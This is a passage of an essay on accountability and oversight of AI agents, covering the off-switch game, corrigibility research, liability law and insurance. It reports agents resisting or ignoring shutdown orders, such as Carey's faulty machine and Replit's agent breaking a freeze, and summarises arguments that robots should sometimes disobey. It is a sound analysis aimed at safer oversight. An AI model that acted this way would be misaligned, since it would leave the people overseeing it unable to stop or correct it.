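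Sealed hardware could still help with accountability. A certificate like TEE_HEE's might have shown whether MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack on Shambaugh. But proof that nobody could interfere with an agent also lets its makers use Roman Storm's defence, that they had no power to prevent what happened. The hardware could instead keep a signed record of every human instruction and still let the operator stop the agent. Outsiders could then see what the operator had told the agent to do, and the operator couldn't claim to have been powerless.

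### Naming a safety lead

Responsibility can also be lost when several agents share a task, even if a person can stop them all. Passi and Singh point out that such teams can fail through poor communication, for example when one agent passes incomplete information to another. Agents might also leave the checking to each other, as people in groups often do. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. One possible remedy is to instruct one agent, as safety lead, to check the team's work.

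An organisation might therefore be able to concentrate responsibility by assigning it, without removing anyone's controls. The argument for removal is that when there are extra overseers, each can assume that another will act or take the blame. Naming who is responsible could solve that problem too. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that when several people share oversight, someone has to allocate their tasks and responsibilities explicitly.

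Even if naming a lead worked for agents, people might not respond the same way. An AI agent named safety lead receives an instruction that makes safety part of its task. A person in that role also has a career and a reputation to protect. Because she would be blamed for a failure, she might check more carefully, or she might hide problems. If her employer gave her the title without time or authority, she would become another moral crumple zone.

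Naming one AI agent to lead a team of agents doesn't make anyone accountable, because the lead agent can't answer for harm the team causes. A company could use a lead agent to improve checks on the team's work, but it would still have to name a person who can stop the whole team and who must explain why she did or didn't stop it.

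## What an override is worth and what liability can replace

A company that names someone to stop its agents still has to decide how much time and money to give her. Spending the money on a safer agent might work better, as might a law that makes the developer pay for the harm. Computer scientists have a simple model of how much a person's veto adds to a machine's decision, and economists have one of how much care people take when they have to pay for accidents. Together, the two models allow a rough comparison of these options.

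### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine built to serve a person would let her switch it off. The machine can immediately take an action whose value to her, *U*, is uncertain, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also tell her the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the shopkeeper's agent is about to delete some old files. There is a 0.9 chance that they are useless and deleting them saves her $10, and a 0.1 chance that they include records worth $50 to her. All figures in this example are invented. If the agent acts at once, the average result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = $4. This is better than switching itself off, so an agent on its own should delete the files.

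If the shopkeeper knows exactly which files she needs, she allows the good deletions and stops the bad ones, so the average rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = $9. In general, deferring to a perfectly rational person is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average of *U* with every loss replaced by zero. Without her, the machine must make the same choice in every case, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0), the larger of the plain average and zero. Deferring is never worth less, because max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* or 0. It is worth more whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. Here the gain is $5, the expected harm she prevents.

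The same reasoning shows that free information can't, on average, hurt someone who uses it rationally. It applies here only because the shopkeeper's answer depends on whether the deletion is good. If lightning switched the agent off one time in ten, it would stop good and bad deletions at the same rate, and the average would fall from $4 to $3.60.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a machine has a reason to keep its off switch if it is uncertain about what the person wants and trusts her judgement. But a designer can't just make the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose badly among its options. In their simulations, this loss was greater when the machine had more options.

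### Overseers who make mistakes

A real shopkeeper will miss some bad deletions and block some good ones. If she blocks a share *d* of the bad ones and a share *f* of the good ones, the average result is 9(1 − *f*) − 5(1 − *d*), or 4 + 5*d* − 9*f*. She improves on the agent alone only if 5*d* exceeds 9*f*. A bad deletion costs five times what a good one earns, but good ones are nine times as common, so she has to block bad ones at more than 1.8 times the rate at which she blocks good ones.

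| Overseer | Bad actions blocked | Good actions blocked | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 0% | 0% | $4.00 |
| Good | 80% | 5% | $7.55 |
| Overcautious | 80% | 50% | $3.50 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $9.00 |

The rubber stamp adds nothing, and the overcautious overseer does harm even though she catches as many bad deletions as the good overseer. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. An overseer who caught bad deletions at that rate would add 68 cents here if she never blocked a good deletion, but would make things worse if she blocked more than about 7.6% of good deletions.

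The share of errors a human overseer catches is not fixed. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for failed oversight, cites a trial in which 40 clinicians read knee scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made when using an AI.

The good overseer adds $3.55 per deletion, so she isn't worth having if her time costs more than that per check. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes a penalty for each question the machine asks and each time the person steps in. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which extends the off-switch game to many steps, a machine learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is low.

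Asking the overseer only about doubtful deletions can help a lot. Suppose the agent can recognise 80 of every 100 deletions as safe and asks only about the other 20, half of which are bad. With the good overseer's error rates, the average rises from $7.55 to $7.95 because she no longer blocks any of the 80 safe deletions by mistake, and she makes a fifth as many checks. This depends on the agent sorting the deletions correctly, since a bad one it classed as safe would never reach her.

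### Whether the machine should overrule the person

If the person makes mistakes, perhaps the machine should sometimes ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proved a more general version. When a person's orders are imperfect, a robot that infers her preferences from those orders and acts on its best estimate can do better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying.

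The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed from the robot's model some of the features that mattered to the person. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features was much safer, since it made the robot more obedient and still let it outperform a blindly obedient one. As a precaution, they also tried having the robot obey the first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain them, and keep obeying if it couldn't. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

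Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered a worse error, a wrong plus or minus sign in the agent's goal. In the shopkeeper's case, this would make a $50 loss look like a $50 gain, so every deletion would seem worthwhile to the agent. It would treat her order to stop as a mistake, and the override would fail in the situation it was meant for.

In Carey's own game, the machine has a 10% chance of such an error, and in half of those cases the error does harm and loses 50. That lowers the average result by 2.5. The machine can never gain more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever she does. Being able to order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores the order. If the programmers instead force the machine to obey a shutdown order, she can average 0.9. But the average turns negative again if the machine can avoid the situations where the order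 works.

Carey therefore argues for a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even when the rest of the program is wrong. This seems right. Lemkin's freeze, for example, was only an instruction to Replit's agent, so it failed when the agent did. A machine may have better information than its overseer about a single deletion, but it still should not control whether its own off switch works.

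The overseer and the machine may also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and a machine that knows whether its code suits the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
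|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits for permission, her best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. She and the machine do better, averaging 7/4, if it runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. Deferring every time is therefore not always best, even when the person is perfectly rational. But if the machine could tell her which code it had, she could allow only the two good combinations and average 2. The best solution here is to inform the overseer, much as Passi and Singh recommend for users of agents.

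### Better oversight or a more careful developer

According to the argument for removing nominal overrides, the developer will take more care once nobody else can take the blame. Suppose that removing the shopkeeper's approval leads the developer to cut the share of bad deletions from 10% to 6%. The average result without an overseer becomes 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 50 = $6.40.

| | Rubber stamp or no overseer | Good overseer |
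|---|---|---|
| 10% of actions are bad | $4.00 | $7.55 |
| 6% of actions are bad | $6.40 | $8.33 |

Removing the overseer gains $2.40 if she approved everything without checking, but loses $1.15 if she was good. To make up for losing a good overseer, the developer would have to cut bad deletions to about 4%. The best result comes from having both a good overseer and a careful developer, so anyone who wants to remove her has to show that the developer won't take care while she is there.

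When the developer takes more care, the value the good overseer adds falls from $3.55 per deletion to $1.93. If each check costs $2.50, she is worth paying for only while the developer is careless. She may also get worse at the job as bad deletions become rarer. A company could therefore have a good reason to drop step approval for ordinary actions, even where it once worked well.

### How liability affects care

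Cutting bad deletions from 10% to 6% prevents $2 of expected harm per deletion. Suppose the extra testing costs the developer $1 per deletion. A developer that pays for all the harm will do the testing, because it spends $1 to save $2. If it expects to pay only a third, which was Tesla's share of the fault in the Miami case, testing saves it only 67 cents, so it won't test. This is the economic case for placing the whole loss on one party.

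Shavell (2005) sets out the general version in *Liability for Accidents*. Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, so it bears both costs and chooses that level out of self-interest.

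Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the court's standard. If the court sets the standard correctly, the injurer will meet it to avoid paying, but the court has to know how much care was best and how much the injurer took. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only the harm. A negligence rule also lets people do too much of a dangerous activity. A developer that had met the standard wouldn't pay for the remaining $3 of expected harm per deletion, and might sell the agent for jobs where the benefit per deletion was less than $3.

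Shared liability can preserve the motive to take care. In Shavell's model, a rule that divides the loss between two careless parties still leads both to take the right amount of care, because each expects the other to be careful and would therefore expect to bear the loss alone if it were careless. This reasoning no longer holds with a nominal overseer, because the developer can be fairly sure that she will fail and share the blame. This is the moral crumple zone in economic terms, and it applies only to overseers who can't meet the court's standard of care.

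Preventing many accidents does require care from two parties. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, for example, that automation bias depends on both how the developer designs the system and how the deployer organises the work. If the developer pays for everything, the deployer has no financial reason to pay for a good overseer, and the result in the example is $6.40 instead of $8.33. If the deployer pays for everything, the developer has no reason to improve the software, and the result is $7.55.

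Shavell found the same problem with victims, who in his model have no reason to be careful if they always receive full compensation. The usual fix is to deny compensation to careless victims. A court could treat deployers similarly by making them pay when they gave an overseer too little time or information. It should judge the conditions the deployer set rather than whether the overseer noticed a particular error, or the rule would bring back the crumple zone.

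Scholars disagree about how far to divide liability for AI. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites Miriam Buiten's argument that developers and users should share it because neither has complete control. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sees a growing consensus, with many caveats, that developers can usually prevent losses most cheaply. If one party can prevent an accident alone, making the other take precautions too would be wasteful. A developer may well be able to prevent accidents alone when the user is a robotaxi passenger, but not when the user is a hospital that decides how many scans a doctor must read in an hour.

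Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled roads where all the cars drive themselves and found that even strict liability, which places the whole loss on the manufacturer, would tend to leave accident risks unchanged. He proposes that damages go to the state instead of the victim. His 2005 survey explains that such a rule gives both sides a reason to be careful, because injurers pay the state and victims bear their own losses. Victims would need their own insurance, however, and legislators might find it hard to explain to them why the government keeps the damages.

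### Losses larger than the company

The most a company can lose through liability is what it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than $100 million.

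Now suppose the agent works for thousands of businesses, and one deletion in 100 million sets off a failure that costs other people $1 billion. That adds $10 of expected harm to every deletion. Even with the careful developer, the average result for society falls from a gain of $6.40 to a loss of $3.60, so nobody should run the agent in this form.

But the developer has assets of $100 million and pays out its profits as it earns them. Assume it collects all the benefits and pays for harm only up to what it can afford. It counts the disaster as costing $1 per deletion instead of $10, so it expects to make $5.40 and carries on.

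Now suppose that a reliable stop control would prevent the disaster at a cost of $2 per deletion.

| | Result for society | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No stop control | −$3.60 | $5.40 |
| Stop control | $4.40 | $4.40 |

Society gains $8 per deletion from the stop control, but the developer loses $1 by installing it. Making the developer fully liable doesn't change this, because the table's figures are already based on full liability. The developer would install the control only if it had more than $200 million in assets.

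This reverses the earlier result for ordinary errors. Liability can replace a poor overseer where the harm is frequent and affordable, because the developer pays for most of it. Liability is a much weaker substitute for the power to stop a rare disaster. In the example, the control would be worth $8 per deletion even though only one deletion in 100 million would need it.

The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing and so has more reason to take it. Precautions may also effectively cost a company less if it would otherwise have lost the money to its victims in bankruptcy. But Trout notes that this second effect matters little when the accident is very unlikely. He also reports strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm.

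Many AI companies are in this position. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that AI legal advice often comes from early-stage firms with limited funds, many of which also limit their liability by contract. The largest technology companies could pay for almost any accident that has happened so far, but not for every accident that AI researchers fear.

### What insurance can add

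Insurance could make the developer pay for the risk of a rare disaster in advance. If the law required full cover, a fair premium would be $10 per deletion without the stop control and nothing with it. The developer would then lose $3.60 without the control and make $4.40 with it, so it would install the control.

A company with only $100 million at stake in a $1 billion loss wouldn't voluntarily buy insurance for the whole loss, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on someone else. This is why Shavell and Trout both discuss making insurance compulsory. According to Trout, a study of drilling companies by Judson Boomhower suggests that such a requirement can improve safety.

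The remedy works only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. An insurer can easily check that a stop button exists, but it is harder to know whether anyone will press it in time. If the premium is the same either way, a fully insured developer saves $2 by leaving out the control. The insurer, expecting this, would charge everyone $10, and the developer would close a service that could have run safely. A service profitable enough to pay the premium would keep running, but without the control.

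Compulsory insurance can make a company less careful than it would be without insurance. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy. Once insured, it may neglect inspections or staff training that the insurer can't observe, because the policy protects the $200 million it would otherwise have at risk.

Insurers could measure how staff respond to planted errors and practice shutdowns, and charge more where staff failed the tests. Insurers have sometimes done such work well, by auditing companies and funding safety research. But Trout's survey of past cases also includes insurers that underpriced premiums to win business, or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information.

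Insurers also don't cover the largest losses. Trout estimates that commercial insurers seem able to provide one company with at most about $20 billion in cover. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payout for a single claim. He concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophes from advanced AI. He wants a law requiring the major developers to insure against such catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer they jointly own. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

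Contracts could make a smaller promise enforceable. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the EU's postponed oversight rules apply in late 2027, only contracts can settle whether a system's human fallback is real. A supplier could promise its customer a large payment if the fallback fails, but this works only if courts will enforce the penalty and the supplier can pay it.

For harm beyond what companies and insurers can pay, Shavell's other remedies include direct safety regulation and criminal penalties. A regulator can require the stop control before the agent runs, as the SEC required brokers to install controls on their trading systems. The regulator needs to know which control to require, but it doesn't have to rely on the developer's fear of damages it couldn't pay. The threat of prison can also influence managers whose company couldn't pay for the damage, provided that prosecutors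 can show which of them was responsible.
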